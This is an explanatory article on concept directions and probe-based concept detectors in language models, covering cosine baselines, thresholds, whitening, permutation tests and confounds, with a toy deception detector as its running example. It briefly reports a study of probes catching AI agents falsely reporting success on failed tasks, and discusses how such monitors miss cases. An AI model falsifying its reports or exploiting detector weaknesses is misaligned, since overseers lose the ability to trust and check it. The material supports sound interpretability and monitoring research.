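# Cosine similarity between concept directions and false positives in concept detectors

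## What are concept directions and concept detectors?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal activity that researchers use to represent a human concept, such as honesty, deception or positive sentiment. A concept detector is a rule built on such a vector. It scores how the network's activity on a new input compares with the direction, and counts the concept as present if the score passes a threshold. Most current work concerns language models, where a detector might pick up deception that isn't evident from the model's text alone. The method is cheap. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, made directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts relevant to AI safety, and the example texts for each pair cost about 48 cents.

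Directions for different concepts often point in similar ways, and researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. A high cosine may indicate that the network treats two concepts as related, or that a detector for one will fire on the other. Whether either inference holds depends on how the directions are produced and how the detector uses them.

### Activations, layers and tokens

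A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and further layers rewrite those lists one after another. A final step turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) represents a text of T tokens at each layer as a table with T rows and k columns. Each row is an activation, the vector of k numbers that the network computes at that layer for one token. Typically, k is several thousand. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations.

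Anyone who builds a detector has to choose which layer and which tokens to read. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read the last token of a text at a layer just below the middle of the model. Scherbakov and colleagues average over all the tokens of a story after the first 50. The choice of layer matters because a direction learned at one layer does not carry over unchanged to the next. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, list this inconsistency across layers among the basic properties of concept vectors.

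### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should a concept correspond to a direction at all? The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from female to male. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general form that most later work cites. If a network represents its features linearly ("feature" is their word for roughly what is here a concept), then an activation is a weighted sum

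h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength with which that feature is present. The claim that networks work this way is the linear representation hypothesis.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weaker claim, that some concepts have directions, is well supported but almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the concepts that don't have one. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, layer, concept and data set. One of their examples shows how much the definition of the concept matters. A network trained on records of Othello games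 represented the state of the board linearly, but researchers missed this at first because they classified the stones as black or white. Linear classifiers made that distinction with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

The survey also distinguishes two claims that are often confused. The first is that a concept can be read from an activation, and the second is that the network uses that part of the activation to produce its output. A detector only needs the first claim to be true.

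Even where concepts have directions, those directions cannot all be at right angles. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to handle far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks get round this limit by letting directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the network laid them out as a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart instead of 90. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others look faintly present too. The interference can be small in high dimensions, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves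 that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover every feature with small error. The proof shows only that this is possible, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy networks resemble real ones.

### Two ways to learn a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations on examples with the concept and on examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

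v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean with the concept and μ₀ the mean without. The direction depends on which examples count as "without". Scherbakov and colleagues point out that contrasting one concept with two different opposites can give two different directions, so they assign a direction to the pair rather than to the single concept. The method needs few examples to be useful. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a difference in means from fifty labelled examples came within 2.1 percentage points of a classifier fitted to the same number of examples.

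That classifier is the second recipe, the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name for classifiers fitted to the layers of image networks, and compared them to thermometers: they take a reading and leave the network as it was. For a single concept the usual probe is logistic regression,

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

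where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b until p matches the labels as well as possible. The vector w then serves as the concept direction. Geometrically it stands at right angles to the boundary that separates the two groups. In work on image networks the same object goes by the name of concept activation vector.

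A third method, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from raw activations, and people then work out what each direction represents.

The two supervised recipes can disagree on the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why. Suppose that true and false statements differ along one direction, and that the statements also vary, for unrelated reasons, along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. The difference in means still points along the first. Logistic regression tilts away from it, because the unrelated variation would blur its scores. A close relative of the probe, the Fisher discriminant, makes the tilt explicit:

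w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance within the groups, a matrix that records how widely the examples of one group spread in each direction. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, logistic regression arrives at this direction too, given enough data.

A made-up network with two-dimensional activations shows the effect. Four deceptive replies give the activations (2, 5), (6, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 4), and four honest ones give (−1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is v = (3, 4). Within each group, the variance is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the two components are uncorrelated. Dividing each component of v by its variance gives the Fisher direction w = (1.5, 8), which gives the vertical component much more relative weight than v does because the examples vary less vertically.

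Neither is always the right choice. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between these two extremes, both for detecting a concept and for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations to change what the model writes. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either among the best directions for detection or closer to the difference in means than they were.

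### The cosine and the two scores

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For v = (3, 4) and w = (1.5, 8), the dot product is 3 × 1.5 + 4 × 8 = 36.5. The lengths are 5 and about 8.14, so the cosine is 36.5 / 40.7, or about 0.90, and the angle is about 26 degrees. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Neighbours in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31.

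Researchers commonly score a new activation h against a direction using either the dot product or the cosine. Let u be the direction scaled to length 1. The dot-product score, h · u, measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Doubling the activation's length doubles this score but doesn't change the cosine score, (h · u) / |h|. Sadeghi and Becker use the dot product, and Scherbakov and colleagues use the cosine. The difference matters in practice because activations vary widely in size. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension within a group of examples was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, a model of similar size from Google.

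### A detector from start to finish

Scaling the difference in means above to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The mean deceptive activation scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the mean honest one scores 1.4. The midpoint, 3.9, will do as a threshold for now. The detector computes 0.6 times an activation's first number plus 0.8 times its second, and reports deception if the result exceeds 3.9.

Testing the detector requires examples that weren't used to build it. Here are fifteen such examples, five deceptive and ten honest, in order of their dot-product score.

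| Activation | Deceptive? | Dot-product score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | yes | 7.0 | 0.99 |
| (5, 3) | no | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| (3, 4) | yes | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | yes | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (2, 4) | yes | 4.4 | 0.98 |
| (3, 3) | no | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| (2, 2) | yes | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| (3, 1) | no | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| (1, 2) | no | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| (2, 1) | no | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| (0, 2) | no | 1.6 | 0.80 |
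| (1, 1) | no | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| (2, 0) | no | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) | no | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The detector fires on the first six rows, which include four of the five deceptive replies and two of the ten honest ones. Its true positive rate, which is how often it fires on inputs with the concept, is therefore 80%. Its false positive rate, which is how often it fires on inputs without the concept, is 20%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is four in six, or 67%.

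Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how common the concept is. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 replies are deceptive and both rates stay the same. The detector catches 8 of the 10 and also fires on 198 of the 990 honest replies, so about 4% of its alarms are correct.

All three figures depend on the threshold. At 5.5, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the detector catches only one of the five deceptive replies. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold because it uses only the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random input with the concept scores above a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The deceptive reply scores higher in 45 of the table's 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. On the same fifteen replies, the Fisher direction ranks 47 pairs correctly, for an AUROC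 of 0.94. The cosine score has an AUROC of 0.85, counting a tie as half. Deceptive activations in this data set tend to be longer than honest ones, but the cosine ignores length, so (5, 5) and (1, 1) both score 0.99. Ignoring length can help when it varies for reasons unrelated to the concept.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold or help in choosing one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, such as reporting success on a failed task, on records of AI agents at work. The probe scored every token the agent wrote and used the highest score for the whole record. Its AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 records with falsification. It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

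### Two different cosines

We have now used the cosine in two ways. The cosine between v and w compares two directions and is a fixed number. The cosines in the last column of the table compare an activation with a direction, so each input gives a new value. Scherbakov and colleagues use both kinds. They compute cosines between directions to check that two halves of their data yield the same vector (0.994 to 0.995) and to sort their concepts into clusters. They compute cosines between activations and directions to search chat logs and web pages for passages that express a concept.

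The cosine between two concept directions does not convert into an activation's cosine score on either direction, or vice versa. For example, v and w have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, but the activation (−4, 3) scores 0 on v, because it is perpendicular to v, and 0.44 on w. An activation can also score high on a direction without containing that direction's concept. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that the score may come from a nearby or correlated direction. When a detector responds to a second concept like this, the two concepts are entangled.

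## How large must a cosine be before it means anything?

Neighbouring features in the toy network's pentagon have a cosine of 0.31 because five directions share two dimensions. A cosine that high would practically never occur between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, but it would be on the low side for two directions computed by subtracting the same neutral texts. A meaningful cosine therefore has to exceed a baseline rather than a fixed value. The baseline is the cosine that the same procedure would produce for unrelated concepts.

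### Random directions

If two random directions in d dimensions are scaled to length 1 and the axes are rotated so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. By symmetry, the cosine has a mean of 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

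In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so a large cosine could easily be chance. For 768 dimensions, *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) gives a variance of about 0.0013, or a standard deviation of 0.036. At 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

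A researcher who searches a large table for its highest cosines needs a stricter baseline, because the largest of many random numbers is well above a typical one. The largest of N random cosines in d dimensions is roughly √(2 ln N / d), though this formula slightly overestimates it. The 1,036 directions of Scherbakov and colleagues form 536,130 pairs. If the directions were random, the highest cosine would be about 0.08.

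### Effective dimension

These figures assume that directions spread evenly over all 4,096 axes, but activations don't. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews evidence that a few outlier dimensions have far more variance than the rest, often linked to token frequency. The directions that sparse autoencoders learn are also spread unevenly. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that their variance falls off along successive axes as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

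A better baseline replaces d with the effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio:

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and each λ is the variance along one principal axis. If all the variances are equal, d_eff equals d. The two-dimensional example from the previous section, with variances of 2 and 0.5, has an effective dimension of 2.5² / 4.25, or about 1.5.

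The dot product of two independent vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ has variance tr(Σ²), and each vector's squared length averages tr Σ. Dividing the dot product's standard deviation, √tr(Σ²), by tr Σ gives a standard deviation of about 1/√d_eff for the cosine.

A single dominant axis can change the baseline greatly. If 4,095 axes each have a variance of 1 and one axis has a variance of 400, that axis holds only 9% of the total variance, yet the effective dimension drops from 4,096 to about 123.

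| Effective dimension | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Largest of 536,130 random cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07–0.08 |
| 768 | 0.036 | about 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.22 | about 0.8 |

The last column assumes that the vectors spread evenly over the effective dimensions. When one axis dominates, the extremes can be even larger. It's also hard to know which covariance to use in the formula, because concept directions may not spread the way raw activations do. Across 17 models, Acharya and colleagues found that difference-in-means directions have an unusually large share of their length along axes where the model's output vectors vary little. An effective dimension is therefore a quick estimate that may be far off.

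Uneven variance is a separate problem from the "narrow cone" that researchers often report, in which all of a model's vectors point roughly the same way. If every activation is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 5, and all these parts are at right angles, any two activations have a cosine of 100/125 = 0.8. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, shows how misleading this can be for text encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. On the same sentence pairs, a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to an average human similarity rating of 0.76 out of 1 for one encoder and 0.19 for another. Concept directions mostly avoid this problem because they are differences between activations, so the shared part cancels.

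### What the subtraction adds

The subtraction can create overlap of its own. Suppose a researcher subtracts one neutral mean n from the mean of each concept:

v₁ = m₁ − n and v₂ = m₂ − n

Suppose the three means are independent and equally far from a common centre. In a high-dimensional space, their directions from that centre are almost at right angles to each other, so the means form a nearly equilateral triangle. The two concept directions run from the corner n to the other two corners, so the angle between them is about 60 degrees and their cosine is about 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated.

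More generally, if the concept means lie at distance c from their centre and the neutral mean lies at distance b, the expected cosine is

b² / (b² + c²)

The cosine is 0 if the neutral mean lies at the centre, and 0.8 if it lies twice as far out as the concept means. The second case can easily happen by accident, for example when short stories about each concept are contrasted with neutral passages from an encyclopaedia. Every direction then includes the difference between a story and an encyclopaedia entry, so every cosine is high.

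Subtracting the grand mean of all K concepts has the opposite effect. The resulting directions must add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If each direction has length L and the average dot product between two different ones is D, then KL² + K(K − 1)D = 0, and the average cosine is

D / L² = −1 / (K − 1)

With 1,036 concepts, the average cosine after centring is −0.001, which is too small to notice. With five concepts it is −0.25, and with two it is exactly −1. If a researcher centres five emotions and finds a cosine of −0.25 between joy and anger, that is just the average value that centring produces.

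The choice of the other concepts matters as well as their number. Scherbakov and colleagues give the example of a direction for calm that subtracts the mean of many other emotions. Most of those emotions are unpleasant, so the direction mostly follows a general axis from negative to positive feeling, and it shifts whenever the list of emotions changes. They instead use pairs of opposites, told in stories that share a setting and characters, so that different directions no longer subtract the same mean. Two pairs can still differ in the same way, for example if both contrast something pleasant with something unpleasant.

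### Noise from small samples

The effects described so far can raise or shift a cosine, but having too few examples usually lowers it. Scherbakov and colleagues built each concept's direction twice from separate stories and compared the two versions. With 8 stories on each side of the contrast, the median cosine between versions was only 0.39–0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories, it rose to 0.91–0.93, still below the near-perfect agreement between directions built from halves of the full set.

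The cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction is its reliability, r. To see what it does to comparisons between concepts, write each estimated direction as the true one plus a random error. In high dimensions the errors lie almost at right angles to the true directions and to each other. They add hardly anything to the dot product but make both vectors longer, so

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

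Psychologists use the same formula for correlations between unreliable tests, and call the effect attenuation. Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.8 would have a measured cosine of only 0.36 if both directions had a reliability of 0.45, and 0.74 if both had a reliability of 0.92. A researcher with eight stories per concept might well conclude that two nearly identical concepts are only loosely related.

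The story experiment can test whether the error is random in this way. If it is, the ratio of noise to signal, (1 − r)/r, should be inversely proportional to the number of stories. Going from 8 stories to 128 should then divide the ratio by 16, raising a reliability of 0.39 to 0.91 and one of 0.47 to 0.93, which are the values Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

The reliability of cosines varies by concept, and it is poor for some of the concepts that matter most for safety. The directions for truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation were all among the slowest 5% to settle in every model tested. The slow pairs tend to be those whose two sides use similar words, as stories about lying and about telling the truth do. A detector can work long before its direction settles, so good detection is not evidence that the direction's cosines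 are reliable. At 8 stories, the median AUROC on new stories was already 0.81–0.93.

Dividing an observed cosine by √(r₁ × r₂) undoes the attenuation on average, but it magnifies the remaining error and can give a value above 1. The correction also fails when the errors aren't independent. If two directions are computed using the same neutral examples, any quirk of those examples affects both and raises the cosine.

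More data of the same kind does not remove every discrepancy. Two language models wrote the stories, and directions built from one model's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with directions for the same concept built from the other's. Classification across the two writers was still almost perfect. The median is a useful upper baseline for comparing concepts learned from different sources. If the directions for two such concepts have a cosine of 0.85, they overlap about as much as two directions for the same concept.

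### Stretching the axes

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second axis threefold turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 3), which have a cosine of 0.32. If the rest of the network divides the second coordinate by three before using it, the network's output doesn't change.

The stretch has the opposite effect on probes. Keeping a probe's scores the same requires dividing its second weight by three, so probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1/3), and their cosine rises to 0.95. A difference in means and a probe's weight vector are both lists of d numbers, but they transform in opposite ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this difference a central point. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the cosines of both unchanged, so comparing a difference in means with a probe by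 cosine assumes that the existing axes are the right ones.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that training doesn't fix the scale of each axis in some real models. They studied linear recommender systems, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. One common training objective depends only on these dot products. Multiplying any coordinate of the user vectors by a constant and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by it therefore changes the cosines but not the predictions or the training loss. In one permitted solution, every item has a cosine of exactly zero with every other item. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

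The result does not hold for a second common objective, which penalises the size of the user vectors and the item vectors separately. This removes the freedom and makes the cosines unique. The proof also covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because their training mixes several kinds of penalty.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, an uneven rescaling would break that constraint, so the ambiguity never arises. Bouhsine overlooks some exceptions in the proof, such as vectors whose two coordinates are always equal in size, which can keep length 1 after an uneven rescaling. The conclusion still holds with enough vectors in general position. Bouhsine concedes that scaling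 the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't remove the ambiguity. This defence applies to many modern text encoders, but hardly to concept directions, which researchers compute after training from activations that weren't held to a fixed length.

Whether a transformer, the usual design of language models, has this freedom depends on which of its vectors one reads. Yao and colleagues show that the queries and keys, the vectors a model compares to decide which earlier tokens to draw on, have it in full. One can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by a matching one without changing the output, so one can't infer anything about the function the model computes from the cosine between two keys. Most concept detectors read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, which this particular transformation does not change. Someone who builds a detector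 for one fixed model can also reply that its weights are fixed, and so are its cosines. Yao and colleagues agree, but add that a more general claim would require the same cosines to appear in other training runs.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

One way to keep the cosine from depending on the axes is to whiten the vectors first, rescaling the space until the data vary equally in every direction. Suppose the activations in the example had a variance of 1 along both axes before the stretch. Afterwards the variance along the second axis is 9, so whitening divides that coordinate by the standard deviation, 3, and the cosine returns to 0.71. The same holds for any other stretch or shear. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) states that, for a related method, whitening leaves only rotations undetermined, and rotations don't affect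 cosines.

Whitening replaces the ordinary dot product u · v with uᵀΣ⁻¹v. The Fisher direction in the previous section already uses this product, since its score for an activation h is the whitened dot product of h with the difference in means. A researcher still has to choose the data used to compute Σ, instead of choosing axes.

The best-known choice comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last activation with that token's unembedding vector. Park and colleagues represent a concept by the difference between the unembedding vectors of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". They want unrelated concepts to be at right angles, and by "unrelated" they mean causally separable. *Toward a Flexible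 Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the definition, under which two concepts are causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values. Male/female and English/French qualify because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, while the truth and falsehood of the same statement would not qualify.

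A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts have a product of zero. The concrete version in use is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes, this equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the vocabulary.

Whitening seems to matter in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a dictionary learned from unwhitened unembedding vectors had no coherent meaning. But right angles after whitening are weak evidence that a model has learned to keep concepts apart. Whitening makes all the variances equal, which raises the effective dimension of the vocabulary back to d. Random directions in thousands of evenly used dimensions are nearly perpendicular even without any learning. *Intricacies of Feature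 Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to later work that extended the approach to categories and hierarchies of concepts. It reports the same geometry for random, meaningless concepts and for whitened unembeddings from an untrained model.

Acharya and colleagues tested the causal inner product on a different task, transferring a concept direction from one language to another. They whitened with the real covariance and also with a fake one that had the same variances along randomly chosen axes. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real version beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time, and the fake version did so 51.0% of the time. Any benefit in that task therefore came from evening out the variances, and the specific axes contributed nothing detectable. The experiment doesn't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular, so it doesn't refute Park and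 colleagues' definition, but it weakens the case that the definition captures something special about meaning.

Σ⁻¹ from the vocabulary is not necessarily the right matrix for directions made from activations, because stretching the unembedding vectors requires shrinking the activations to keep the same token scores. For a difference in means, the natural choice is the covariance of the activations themselves. Estimating it takes many examples, because with fewer examples than dimensions the matrix has no inverse unless one adds a correction.

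### Taking the top of the table as significant

Some researchers skip the baseline and call a cosine significant if it is high compared with the other cosines they observed. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) used this approach to ask which psychological theory of trust best matches the language model GPT-J-6B. For each concept, they had GPT-4o write 100 positive and 100 negative one-line stories about the same two women, both software engineers. They took the difference in means at each of GPT-J-6B's 28 layers and averaged these differences into one vector per concept. They first did this for 30 emotions and traits, each in both directions between the two women, which gave 60 concepts and 1,770 pairs. The top 20% of these pairs started at a cosine of 0.6, so they made that the threshold for significant alignment.

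Any table of cosines has a top 20%, even when the directions are random. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the top 20% would start at about 0.013. The observed threshold of 0.6 is far higher, so the 60 directions do share something, but we can't tell what from the threshold alone. At that percentile, they are no more spread out than random directions in three dimensions, for which the threshold would also be exactly 0.6.

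A general contrast between good and bad behaviour could be one of those axes. Half of the reference concepts are positive, such as friendliness, and half are negative, such as cruelty. Of the 1,770 pairs, 870 join two concepts of the same sign. If nearly all of the high cosines fall among those, about 41% of same-sign pairs pass a threshold meant to admit only the top 20% of all pairs. Trust is compared mostly with favourable traits, and 14 of the 20 concepts on its list pass, led by confidence at 0.92. But a good–bad axis can't be the whole explanation. Benevolence has a cosine of −0.14 with trust, and willingness to take risks for a colleague has −0.85, even though the prompts describe both as kind behaviour. Debnath and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the model and the theories. It could also be an accident of the stories used, and comparing directions computed from each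 half of the stories would help to decide.

The ranking of theories also depends on the measure used. Debnath and colleagues favour the theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone, which has the highest average cosine (0.73) and the most concepts above the threshold (eight). But that theory also lists the most concepts (ten). McKnight's theory has a larger share above the threshold, with five of six.

### A permutation baseline

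A permutation test measures the baseline directly by shuffling the concept labels and keeping everything else the same. It takes only a few steps for difference-in-means directions.

1. Fix the texts, layer, tokens, subtraction and any whitening. Build the real directions and record their cosines.
2. Scramble the labels. If each text with the concept has a matched text without it, toss a coin for each match and swap the two labels on heads. If several concepts share one neutral set, pool all the texts, deal them out again into groups of the original sizes, and subtract the same scrambled neutral group from every concept group.
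3. Rebuild the directions from the scrambled labels and compute the cosines again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. For a single pair chosen in advance, count how many scrambled cosines are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,001. This is the p-value.
5. To search a whole table, keep only the highest cosine from each scrambled table. A real cosine has to exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima, which accounts for the number of pairs.
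6. Split the real examples in half and compute each direction's reliability. Where it is low, a small cosine is no evidence that two concepts are distinct.
7. Build directions for several real but unrelated concepts with the same recipe, and see how high their cosines go. Scrambling the labels also wipes out differences in tone, genre and general pleasantness between the two groups of texts, so a pair can pass the permutation test on those alone. Only a comparison with other real concepts can show whether the pair has more in common than that.

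## What makes two learned directions similar?

A cosine that exceeds its baseline can still have several causes. Take directions for lying and flattery, each computed as a difference in means over labelled replies. At least four things could make them similar:

- The network may reuse a component. Lying and flattery both involve saying something the speaker doesn't believe, and a network could compute that once and draw on it for both.
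- The two concepts may have occurred together in the network's training text, which could lead it to represent them with overlapping directions.
- They may occur together in the researcher's examples. If most of the flattering replies are also lies, the flattery direction will contain some lying.
- Both directions may contain a common by-product that belongs to neither concept, such as a gushing style or a general sense of "bad".

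Reuse and co-occurrence in training make the network's own directions overlap. The other two causes come from the examples used to learn the directions, and they can produce a high cosine even if the network's own directions for lying and flattery are at right angles.

### Co-occurrence in the examples

Suppose a network represents concepts A and B by perpendicular directions a and b, both of length 1. An activation is then

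h = x_A a + x_B b + everything else

where x_A is 1 if the text contains A and 0 if it doesn't, and x_B does the same for B. Assume that everything else averages out. The difference in means for A contains a in full, because A is always present in one group and always absent in the other. It also contains some of b, in proportion to how much more often B appears in the group with A:

v_A = a + δb, where δ = P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

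If the two concepts are equally common in the examples, B raises the probability of A by the same δ, so v_B = b + δa. The dot product of v_A and v_B is 2δ and each has a squared length of 1 + δ², which gives

cos(v_A, v_B) = 2δ / (1 + δ²)

In a hypothetical set of 200 texts, 75 contain both concepts, 25 contain only A, 25 contain only B, and 75 contain neither. B appears in 75% of the texts with A and 25% of those without it, so the difference, δ, is 0.5. The two learned directions are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8, although the network's own directions have a cosine of 0.

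| Rise in probability, δ | Cosine between the learned directions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 |

Even a weak link between the concepts in the examples therefore gives a much higher cosine than random directions in thousands of dimensions would have. Researchers often collect separate examples for each concept, so the two values of δ can differ. If the probability of B is 0.5 higher with A than without it in the examples for A, but the examples for B show no link, the cosine is 0.45.

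Unequal strength makes the problem worse. If b is three times as long as a, the same 200 texts give v_A = (1, 1.5) and v_B = (0.5, 3) along the two axes, with a cosine of 0.91. The direction labelled A then has a cosine of 0.83 with b and only 0.55 with a.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues deliberately varied the link between the concepts "red" and "triangle". They built Elements, a synthetic data set whose images each contain several small shapes that vary in colour, texture, size and position, and trained a separate image network on each of three versions. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

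For each concept, linear classifiers were trained to separate images containing it from random images like those in the network's training set. The training was repeated to get several directions per concept, and the cosines were averaged. Red and triangle had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, their cosine was close to that between two directions for the same concept.

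The rise would be expected from co-occurrence, but the experiment can't show whether the training images or the examples caused it, because both changed together. In the third version, the examples alone might be enough to cause the rise. If the example images follow the same rule as the training images, "contains red" and "contains a triangle" pick out the same images. The two classifiers then have the same task, so their directions should agree however the network stores colour and shape.

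With three colours, three shapes and every permitted combination equally common, difference-in-means directions would have a cosine of about 0.79 if the features were perpendicular and equally strong. The association in the second version is smaller, probably partly because Nicolson and colleagues used classifier weights instead, and classifiers can discount a feature that varies within both groups.

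Mutually exclusive concepts often had negative cosines. A shape in Elements has only one colour, and the directions for different colours pointed partly away from each other. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the network has encoded the exclusion, so that its direction for red also stands for "not blue" and "not green". But the comparison with other images could produce the same pattern by itself. If red, green and blue are equally common and have perpendicular directions r, g and b, the difference in means for red is

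v_red = r − ½g − ½b

because shapes that aren't red are green half the time and blue the other half. The direction for green has the same form, and the cosine between the two is −0.5. This is also the value that centring three unrelated concepts produces, so a negative cosine between colours doesn't show that the network itself placed them in opposition.

Nicolson and colleagues then tested how the overlap affects TCAV, a common measure of which concepts a network uses. TCAV takes all the images of a class, nudges each activation slightly along a concept direction, and calculates the share of images for which the network's output for that class goes up. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangle should score high. This held in the first version of Elements, but in the second, red scored high as well.

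The network probably wasn't relying on red. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly, although triangles came in other colours too. The overlap offers a simple explanation. If the learned direction for red is r + δt, where t is the direction for triangle, a nudge along it changes the output by

(effect of r) + δ × (effect of t)

Even if red has no effect, the sum is positive whenever triangle has a positive effect. TCAV counts how often the output rises, not by how much, so a small δ can give a perfect score. For the same reason, the error-free test doesn't fully rule out an effect of red. The network could give red a slight positive weight without ever making a mistake, and TCAV would count that the same as a large one.

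### A by-product that many directions share

If the examples of concept A and the examples of concept B both differ from their comparison groups in the same third respect, both learned directions include that difference. This raises their cosine in the same way as a shared neutral mean. Even a carefully chosen comparison group can introduce such a difference. In a study of skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues first contrasted each clinical sign with random images, and the classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy. Contrasting each sign with images that lacked it raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the directions for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" then both include the change from no streaks to streaks, which raises the cosine between these opposed concepts.

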